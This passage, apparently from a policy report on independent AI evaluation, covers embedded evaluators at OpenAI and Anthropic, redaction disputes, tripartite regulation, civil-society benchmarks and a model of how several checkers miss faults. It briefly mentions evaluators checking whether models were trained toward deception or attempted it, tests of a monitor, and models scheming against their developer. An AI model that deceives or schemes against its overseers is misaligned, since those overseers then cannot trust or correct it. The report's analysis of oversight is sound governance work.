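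| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, if they affected its conclusions |

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. It can publish what it learns in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true but awkward account out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

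Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that severe risks can arise before release, this rule keeps the most important results from the public. Transluce can give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

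Boise State Public Radio reports Von Arx as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. thezvi welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By Brundage and colleagues' standards, most of this work looks like a deep version of AAL-1 because it examines selected models and claims, while METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2.

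In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was disappointed that Meinke had gone public while the two sides were still negotiating.

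Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it is more likely to matter than a small experiment. But Apollo has to judge whether training encouraged deception and whether models attempted it during internal use, and one stage of one model's training can't answer either question for the whole company. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be useful if readers treated it as a failure to establish safety, but OpenAI could still describe the model as independently assessed.

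Meinke could complain while Apollo's team was still working with OpenAI, but the evaluators who tested OpenAI's monitor over the summer had less freedom to discuss their limits. Transluce's six-week pilot began in early December, so it will not end before mid-January 2027.

### Redacting the evidence

Developers, like government testers, have good reason to keep the details of safeguards secret. They also want to protect their training methods, which could save a rival years of work. Embedded evaluators may later work for a competitor, and even honest ones will remember what they saw. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

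Both measures have drawbacks. Staff will say less to an evaluator if a colleague is listening for leaks. A rule against working at two developers would be easier to justify for individuals than for organisations, because METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and the field has few alternatives. An organisation that has worked with several developers can also tell when one is doing something unusual. As a compromise, Anthropic and METR separated the embedded team from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

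Some confidential information is also evidence that a model or company is dangerous. On 5 November METR published a report, separate from its embedded work, on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

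thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR also said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, and members of METR's team disagreed about parts of the analysis. Outsiders therefore could not judge which side was more convincing.

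Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would make the danger worse.

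The second argument is serious, because a public report on how to accelerate AI research could cause the problem it warns about. The argument is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion, but the redactions removed the evidence that would have let other experts confirm it, dispute it or work out what to do.

A second group of experts could read the unredacted report under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether they agreed. This would show whether the conclusion depended on one team's judgment, though it would not help the public check the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A board can order changes, but its members have reason to protect the company.

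### The bank examiner comparison

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The comparison makes sense for access, because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, and an examiner who works there every day is more likely to notice trouble than one who reads an annual report.

Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. Federal examiners in the United States can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop and can fine it. METR works inside Anthropic because the company invited it. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR there, show it a particular document or act on what it finds.

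METR is freer to publish than bank examiners are, because American regulators generally keep examination reports and ratings confidential. But bank examiners report to an agency that can act on their findings, usually without telling the public, while the public that METR informs has no direct power over Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could say so, but it would lose its access to the company just when people most wanted to know what was happening there.

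Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objects to the comparison because of the difference in staff numbers. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 resident examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank left data about the trades out of reports to its regulator, and that examiners did not follow up on warning signs. Even a large team with legal powers can therefore miss a disaster if the company controls the information.

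Anthropic has far fewer employees than JPMorgan, so six evaluators may be a larger presence there than they would be at the bank. But the amount of material to review depends more on how much work Anthropic's models do than on how many people it employs. Thousands of agents can produce more transcripts in a day than six people could read in a year, and evaluators who use AI to read them have to worry about what the AI missed.

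Banking rules also offer a partial answer to worries about staff moving between rivals. US law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from working for a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for AI auditors, and OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors includes them. A strict version would bar an evaluator from joining any rival of a company she had worked inside, which could cover most of the industry. Small nonprofits would then have trouble recruiting unless they could afford to pay people for the year-long wait.

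## What civil society groups add, and their own biases

Examiners who stay at a bank long enough to understand it may also grow too friendly with it. Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued that this understanding and excessive friendliness come from the same source. In *Tripartism* (1991) and *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they proposed bringing in a public interest group as a third party, with the power to act when the regulator does not.

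They start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm can cut its sulphur pollution in good faith or do as little as it can get away with, and the regulator can be flexible or insist on every rule. The table shows how much sulphur the firm removes and what it pays:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm acts in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
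| Firm evades the rules | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves money by evading and the regulator removes more sulphur by being strict. Yet both prefer good faith from the firm and flexibility from the regulator to evasion and strictness. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can answer cheating with hostility, which makes cooperation worthwhile.

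Capture changes what the regulator cares about. Suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public, and that the regulator gives the firm's costs a weight of α and the public's benefit a weight of 1 − α. If the firm evades, a strict response gains the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million. The regulator therefore punishes the firm only if:

(1 − α) × 1 > α × 2

This holds when α is below one-third. A more sympathetic regulator lets the firm cheat, and the public gets 50 tons instead of 100.

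However, some sympathy is useful. If a firm acting in good faith has already removed 100 tons, a strict regulator could demand extra equipment that removes 25 more, again gaining the public $1 million and costing the firm $2 million. A regulator with an α above one-third would leave the firm alone, which is better overall. In this example, the same degree of sympathy that stops the regulator from making petty demands also stops it from punishing cheats. A third party has to get cheats punished without pushing the regulator to be petty with firms acting in good faith.

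Braithwaite had earlier helped study 96 Australian regulators. They were less inclined to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and hired many people from that industry. Government testers of frontier models fit all four conditions. The usual remedies for capture are rotating staff and limiting their discretion, but both make cooperation harder, and there are too few AI testers to rotate them much.

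### The third party at the table

Under tripartism, a public interest group has the right to see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. The group can then punish the firm directly, or punish a regulator that fails to act. An official tempted to overlook a violation knows that the group has the same information and can take the case to court.

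Most Australian states were moving towards this system for workplace safety. Union safety representatives could accompany an inspector, question her at the end of the visit and read her report. If she did not shut down a dangerous machine, they could pursue the case themselves.

AI has nothing comparable. METR's staff at Anthropic nearly have the first right, but only because Anthropic invited them, and no outside group sees everything CAISI sees. The third right depends on there being a law to enforce. California has such a law, SB 53, but only the state's attorney general can sue for its penalties, so the Midas Project could only complain when it thought OpenAI had broken the law.

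A regulator or developer that chose its own civil society critic could choose a group that rarely criticises. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that either the state or an umbrella body of public interest groups should choose the group, and they discuss two ways to give citizens a say. Political parties could tell voters before an election which groups they would appoint, or the state could give every citizen a voucher to donate to a group and appoint the groups that received the most.

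The chosen group could also be captured. A firm might fund it or hire its leaders, or the leaders might enjoy their seat too much to risk losing it. Adding another group to watch the first only moves the problem, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the seat to be contestable. Rival groups would get the same information and could accuse the incumbent of selling out and try to replace it. A group can also have some effect on meetings it doesn't attend. In the early 1980s an Australian consumer federation could staff only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It asked some of the others for their drafts and minutes, so they knew it might turn up if they neglected consumers.

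A civil society group that can read a chemical test report may have dozens of potential rivals for its seat in oversight. Competition for a seat in AI oversight would be weaker, because so few organisations can test models for advanced hacking.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. A critic objects in *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* that they underestimate the subtle ways interest groups influence policy, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the general welfare. The objection is strong for AI, where an appointed group could have its own commercial or political reasons for wanting strict rules. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the group does not have to be selfless. They would let car rental companies contest a law on car quality, because those companies would notice bad cars. By the same logic, hospitals or insurers might be good critics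 of AI testing, provided nobody mistook their interests for everyone's.

### The CSIS cycle

Jensen and Reynolds, who object to any sole arbiter of AI systems, give civil society groups a larger role earlier in the process than tripartism does. Under tripartism, the groups check how a regulator enforces existing rules, whereas in the CSIS model they help write the test.

| Stage | Civil society | AI companies and other technical providers | Public bodies |
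|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a test | Explains what communities need, writes scenarios and helps choose the scoring | Turn that knowledge into a workable benchmark | Supply data and knowledge of public services |
| Running it and reporting | Interprets the results and publishes them in plain language | Supply computing power, hosted models and technical help | Compare the results with their own goals and share them |
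| Acting on the results | Reports how products affect people and presses those who ignore problems | Improve their models | Change how they use AI, or stop a use that is too risky |

After the last stage the cycle starts again, because benchmarks go out of date as models and circumstances change. If a city used AI to decide who gets a benefit, a tenants' group might know that many applicants have irregular incomes, but a developer's engineers might never think to include such people in a test.

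Jensen and Reynolds make three recommendations. First, federal and state legislators should help civil society take part by funding think tanks, universities and local groups, and Congress should work out which committees could hold routine hearings on benchmarks. Second, legislators should use laws or tax breaks to encourage companies and agencies to work with these groups. Third, and perhaps most importantly, American foundations should jointly fund several large benchmarking projects.

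Jensen and Reynolds also say that benchmarking should be "free of both government and industry interests". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their design, in which companies supply the computing power and the models, agencies supply data, and legislators supply money and incentives. A group that depends on all of them has reason to please each one. Jensen and Reynolds recognize part of the problem, warning that powerful interests could steamroll small groups, but they mostly rely on foundations to solve it.

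The contradiction is smaller for some tests than for others. CSIS's own foreign policy benchmark produced 66,473 data points. If each took 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, the total cost would be about $665, which a small think tank could pay without outside funding. A group that tests public models with written questions can therefore be almost as independent as Jensen and Reynolds want. But a group that needs a model without safeguards depends on the developer, and one that needs classified intelligence about weapons depends on the government, however large its grants.

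### What the foreign policy benchmark found

In March 2025, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The scenarios covered deterrence and crisis escalation, military intervention, alliances and cooperation. The researchers looked for patterns in the actions that each model recommended, and later added a DeepSeek model.

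In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Meta's smaller Llama model, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2 tended to choose escalation, while the Claude, GPT and Mistral models and the larger Llama tended to reduce the conflict. The two Llama models differed even though Meta built both, so a buyer could not infer a model's behaviour from its developer. All eight models recommended escalation more often for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia.

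An escalatory answer in these tests is not necessarily wrong, because deterrence sometimes requires a threat and a crisis that never happened has no known correct answer. The difference between countries is easier to interpret, since a model that changes its advice depending on which country is involved may be copying old patterns from its training data. But choosing an option in a written scenario is different from the work software does in a military headquarters, and most of the models were obsolete by late 2026.

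CSIS built the benchmark with Scale AI, which called its own evaluation team "the leading evaluation partner" for the best language models when it announced the benchmark. Meta bought its stake in Scale three months after the paper came out. The paper did not favour Meta, since it found the smaller Llama to be among the most escalatory models, but any later update would be made jointly with a firm that a tested developer partly owns.

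CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that defence agencies, diplomats and developers use the benchmark before deploying a model. The think tank has also proposed a larger set of defence tests, made with partners in industry and government. Both recommendations come from an organisation that would help to build the tests, and neither shows that any agency has changed a system as a result.

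### Weval, and an audit that changed products

Weval, run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, lets people without technical training write evaluations. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of 2025, describes several. Before Sri Lanka's local elections, the project and local groups asked chatbots practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included the local context. In India, a group called SimPPL tested advice on reproductive and maternal health in three languages, using questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. Few developers would write either test, because neither would help them sell a frontier model.

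In another project, relevant to government overreach, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI system politically biased. They produced 400 prompts and 107 scoring criteria, and the Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 70% agreement across the political groups. An agency that has to buy "neutral" models could defend a standard like this more easily than one written by a president's staff. However, the organisers chose the participants and ran the discussions, and most participants could share a prejudice.

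The review claims that Weval's evaluations "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" at AI companies in 2025, and that governments in India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka received independent assessments. These claims are self-reported, and the review does not name a model that a developer changed or a purchase that a government cancelled as a result. A nonprofit that depends on grants has an incentive to overstate its influence.

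Independent testers have had a measurable effect elsewhere. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs got at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7% with IBM's. All three companies released new versions within about seven months. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test and added Amazon, which the first audit had not covered:

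| Program | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ (from the Chinese firm Megvii) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's result suggests that public exposure, rather than general progress in the technology, drove much of the improvement. It does not prove this, since the companies differed in other ways, and Amazon disputed the method. Because the second audit used the same set of photographs, the three companies may also have tuned their programs to it. But anyone could measure the change, so it did not depend on the auditors' word. They needed only the versions that the companies sold to customers, so no company could have stopped the audit by refusing special access. (Even this audit had a link to the industry, because Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm at the time.)

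The case also shows that this kind of pressure suits faults that are easy to count, embarrassing and fairly cheap to fix, such as errors on photographs. But if a company learns that its model could help a terrorist, it may be able to fix the problem only by making the model worse or delaying it, and the evaluator may not be able to publish the details.

### Money, law and computing power

Jensen and Reynolds hope foundations will pay for this work, but they rarely do. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that about a dozen institutions spend most of the $350 million to $600 million a year that goes to AI for development in poorer countries, and found none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. The large programmes ask applicants to show that they are aware of responsible AI, which an applicant can do in a paragraph. Reserving 1% of that total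 for outside testing would provide $3.5 million to $6 million a year. Government funding has a similar gap. *Open Veins* cites an analysis of two decades of EU research funding, which found that fewer than a third of the calls for AI projects mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, ethics or responsibility.

Researchers who find funding may still face legal trouble. To test a safeguard, they have to try to defeat it, which developers' terms of service usually forbid. The developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that they had collected data without permission. A community group without a university's lawyers may drop the project.

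American law protects some testers better than others. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith research into security flaws under the main anti-hacking law. That policy may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, because such a researcher is not looking for a security flaw. The policy also does not stop companies from suing. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said the law should explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination and harmful output.

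Many speakers supported a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who follow set rules will not face legal action. It would also need to stop developers from closing those researchers' accounts, which they need for testing. Developers could reasonably ask for conditions in return, such as private notice before publication and no use of real customers' data. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it is not clear whom a researcher should notify when the flaw is in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products.

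Researchers in poorer countries can also depend on others for the resources to run their tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control. An evaluator has design authority if it decides what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority if it controls the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. They examined 12 evaluation projects about Africa from 2022 to 2025 and found three common patterns. In some projects, Africans supplied data or labour for other people's tests. In others, they designed the test but could not run or sustain it without outside resources. The best-placed projects had at least some of both kinds of authority but lacked the resources to grow. No project with design authority alone achieved more than partial independence.

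The same division appeared when government testing institutes from several countries ran joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated and labelled data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyans received credit as co-authors, but they may not have been able to repeat the test to see whether a later model still helped fraudsters.

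Twelve projects are a small sample, and Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, which may leave out work that nobody wrote up. They also count a philanthropic grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls, because the funder usually cannot withdraw it at will. That classification is generous, since grants run out and the evaluator will want another. Their main point still holds. A Nairobi council that wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Kiswahili may have people who can write the test but have to wait for someone in London or Singapore to run it.

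### Who gains from an alarming result

Civil society groups can also have an incentive to overstate danger. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a post written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, Anton Leicht argues that journalists and social media reward evaluators for showing that a model can do something frightening. A model that does it 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does it 50% of the time, so evaluators gain little from the slower work of measuring how often it would happen in ordinary use.

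An evaluator can produce alarming results without being dishonest. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An evaluator that publicises its most striking result will therefore usually have something alarming to show, just as a developer that tests many variants will usually have a high score. In both cases, the remedy is to publish every test and the number of trials.

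Leicht notes that developers may welcome findings that a model can scheme or hack, since these make it sound powerful. He also fears that people will get used to such findings. If evaluators report alarming abilities and the developer releases the model anyway without disaster, sceptics will cite the episode the next time evaluators raise an alarm. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and to state whether it concerns the present model or a future one. Part of the value of this approach is that evaluators could be proved wrong.

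Leicht's other complaint is that many safety evaluators share donors with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation, so these groups are in effect asking for more work for their donors' other grantees. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced support for the bill.

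The Collective Intelligence Project's published list of funders includes Google's charitable arm and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. It also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the project's partners. There is no sign that any of these organizations changed a result, and publishing the list lets readers check for influence. But a critic could portray the project as a friend of the AI industry or of its opponents.

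METR's record is the best evidence against the charge of sensationalism. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers and reported that AI tools had made them 19% slower. The programmers had expected the opposite, and the result did not support warnings of runaway progress. METR also chose not to present the longest of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as the true one. Evaluators can also fairly say that they study dangerous abilities because a warning after the damage is useless, and that donors who worry about AI are the most willing to fund the work.

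This does not answer the point about shared funders. Kalkar and colleagues note that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who declines a developer's money still has her own beliefs about AI. If most evaluators hold similar beliefs and depend on the same few donors, the competition between groups that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on to keep them honest will also be weak. Donors who think the dangers are exaggerated could help by paying for competent evaluations of their own.

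Leicht would turn evaluators into ordinary companies without a mission and let government institutes or civil society groups decide what to commission from them. This would separate doing evaluations from lobbying for them. It would work only if those institutes or groups had the money, because a company without a mission has even more reason to please its customers, and the richest customers are currently the developers.

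### When strong associations fail

Jensen and Reynolds take their faith in civil society from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s and thought that voluntary associations protected its democracy. They concede that the historical evidence is mixed. The political scientist Sheri Berman has shown that Germany in the 1920s was full of clubs and societies, which the Nazis used to recruit. Researchers have described similar patterns in Spain and Italy.

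A 2017 study of 229 German towns and cities by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that people joined the Nazi Party faster where there were more associations per head. In towns one standard deviation above the average on this measure, people joined at least 15% faster. The link held even for choirs and chess clubs, probably because members heard about the party from people they trusted. But the link disappeared in German states with more stable governments.

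A club that spreads a political movement is very different from a university that tests chatbots, so the parallel is loose. The finding about stable governments is more useful. If it carries over, civil society groups will do the most good where courts and public agencies already work fairly well, and will be a poor substitute where those have failed. A nonprofit can show that an agency hid a test result, but someone must still have the power to make the agency publish it.

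## How a mixed system divides the work

A mixed system is meant to give developers, governments and outside evaluators the work that each does best. But someone has to decide who does what, and several checkers can still make the same mistake.

### Who can write a test, and who should

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, propose a way to decide who should develop a test. Developing one includes working out how a harm could happen, writing questions that would reveal the danger, and choosing how to draw out the model's abilities. A government institute could do this alone or with contractors, outside groups could do it with grants, or the model's developer could do it.

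The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between them, but the memo numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies these eight to a test of whether a model gives detailed help with an advanced biological weapon and to a test of fairness in hiring. The memo discusses only the first test.

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Fairness in hiring |
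|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare, though governments employ some of the experts | Employment law, which many universities and firms know |
| Secret information | Possibly classified | Nothing classified, but applicants' records are private |
| Urgency | High if models are close to having the ability | High if employers already use the product |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weak for a developer, since the public would bear most of the harm | Weak for the seller, since rejected applicants bear it |
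| Access needed | Deep, including ways round the safeguards | The product as the employer uses it |
| Cost | High | Fairly low |
| Skill in the method | Advanced techniques for drawing out abilities | Ordinary statistics |
| Whether others can verify the test | Hard, because much of it is secret | Easy, because others can repeat it |

A mixed system first identifies who is capable of writing a test, then chooses among them based on who would be quickest and who has no conflict of interest. If a capable candidate has a conflict, the choice also depends on whether a public body would notice if that candidate's test didn't work.

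The weapons test needs deep access and possibly classified information, which rules out most outside groups. The potential harm is too great to leave the test to a developer with a product to sell. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should write it themselves.

Many organisations could write a test for the hiring software, so the choice depends on their incentives. The company that sells the software could probably write one fastest, but it wants its software to pass. Because others can cheaply repeat the test, a regulator could still let the company write it if the company published its method. The regulator could also pay a university to write a second test.

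A mixed system can assign two tests on the same subject to different people. Testing whether a model helps a novice use published information about pathogens requires biologists but probably no secret information. Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments fund several outside groups to develop such tests, and perhaps require developers to write some that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model. If the developer plans to release the model's weights, the test writers need deeper access, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

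The criteria have no weights and sometimes conflict. For example, when a danger is urgent, the need for speed may favour the developer, which also has the strongest incentive to find no danger. Thurnherr and colleagues admit that their framework is too general to settle every case. Some of them worked for Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could receive the grants they recommend, but people with no experience of writing these tests would have struggled to produce the memo.

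They also warned that spending cuts could make a government institute a "single point of failure", and wanted independently funded evaluators to reduce that risk. Seventeen months later the American centre stopped publishing its assessments because officials told it to, not because it lacked money. They also thought that institutes in countries with frontier developers might run critical tests for institutes elsewhere. That looks riskier now, because the White House asked American developers in 2026 to hold new models back from British testers, so a country that gave up its own testing could end up with no results.

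### Testing the model and testing the product

Kalkar and colleagues point out that an employer can use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need an independent check. The weapons test therefore belongs with the model, before release, and the hiring test with the product, in the workplace where an employer uses it. One way to divide the six steps of a check would be:

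| Step | Weapons test | Hiring test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Government scientists with security clearances | Outside researchers and groups that represent applicants |
| Getting access | Developer supplies the model with its safeguards off | Seller and employer supply the product, its settings and past decisions |
| Running the test | Government tester, helped by the developer's specialists | Outside evaluator that neither company chose |
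| Interpreting the result | Government tester and a second cleared team | Outside evaluator, whose data others can reanalyse |
| Publishing | The conclusion and the number of trials | The full method and results |
| Responding | An authority that can delay the release | The employer, a regulator or a court |

Evidence from other industries gives some support for having government do the weapons test. A study of nine auditing regimes, cited by Thurnherr and colleagues, found that public bodies, or private bodies they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where risks were high and information was sensitive. But too much public involvement could make a system less efficient, according to the study.

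The hiring test could be simple. An evaluator writes 1,000 job applications and submits each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose the product shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance with 1,000 pairs, but it easily could with 50. Anyone with access to the product could repeat the test.

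The evaluator would need the employer's records to learn whether managers follow the product's advice, and the developer's records to find out why the model prefers men. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside contractor for data about its own automated system and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely records. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to share information with companies that build products on them.

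Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool, so the students could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. A legal requirement may therefore lead to few published fairness audits, even when the audits are cheap and easy to repeat.

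### What three checkers catch

If a developer, a government tester and an outside evaluator each miss a certain kind of fault 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Their mistakes may have a common cause, however. Suppose that in 20% of cases someone has withheld a record that every checker needs, so all of them miss the fault. If s is the share of such cases, r is the chance that a checker misses the fault in the other cases, and n is the number of checkers, the chance that all of them miss it is:

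s + (1 − s) × r^n

With s at 20% and r at 12.5%, each checker alone still misses 30% of faults (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But extra checkers now help much less:

| Checkers | All miss the fault, if mistakes are independent | All miss it, if withheld records blind everyone 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 20% |

Hiring a hundred more checkers would still leave 20% of faults missed. Getting the missing record in half of those cases would cut that share to about 10%, even with only three checkers. A legislature that wants fewer missed faults should therefore focus on access to records once it has two or three competent checkers.

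Withheld records can mislead several teams at once. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack received a fuller set of OpenAI's transcripts only after they noticed gaps. If three teams had worked from the first set, they could all have reached the same wrong conclusion and appeared to confirm one another.

Shared beliefs can have a similar effect. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warn that evaluators and developers' staff form an ideological "monoculture" because they move in the same circles and think alike about AI's dangers. Three teams that all expect a model to fail by scheming against its developer may never check whether it gives bad advice about medicines. Using different kinds of evidence would help more than using different organisations. One team could read the training code, another test the product, and a third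 collect customer complaints.

Checkers can also report that they don't know. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. If at least one checker reports the missing record half the time, the share of faults that get through without a warning falls from 20% to about 10%, though the warning is useful only if nobody treats it as a pass.

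### How many objections should stop a release

More checkers also raise more false alarms. Suppose that each of the three wrongly objects to 10% of sound models, and that any one objection blocks a release. The chance that a sound model gets past all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the system stops 27% of sound models. Requiring two or three objections stops far fewer, but lets more faults through:

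| Objections needed to stop a release | Sound models stopped | Faulty models released, if misses are independent | Faulty models released, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Two | 2.8% | 22% | 23% |
| Three | 0.1% | 66% | 46% |

If the checkers' misses are independent, letting any one of them block a release catches many more faulty models than requiring two objections. With the shared blind spot, it catches only about three more of every hundred faulty models, and it blocks nearly ten times as many sound ones.

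The better rule depends on how much harm a faulty model could do. Suppose one model in ten has the fault. With the shared blind spot, letting a single objection block a release is worth the extra delays only if releasing a faulty model is at least 67 times as bad as stopping a sound one. A model that helps someone start an epidemic could easily be that bad. An unfair hiring tool probably isn't, because the employer can correct it and reconsider the people it rejected. A regulator might reasonably wait for a second objection before blocking a tool like that.

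A single objection could also trigger a quick retest by another team instead of a ban. A false alarm would then usually delay a product by a week or two rather than keep it off the market. But a retest won't catch faults that nobody objected to, and the new team may repeat the first team's mistake if it gets the same incomplete records.

### A market in licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed.

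Legislators can take years to write a technical rule, while a private regulator could change its tests within weeks and pay enough to hire experts. A government could oversee the system with a smaller staff because it would mainly judge outcomes. Judging outcomes would suit AI used in hiring or driving, where officials can compare how often different groups get interviews or count car crashes. It would work less well for weapons, because officials can't count the attacks that a model might make possible next year.

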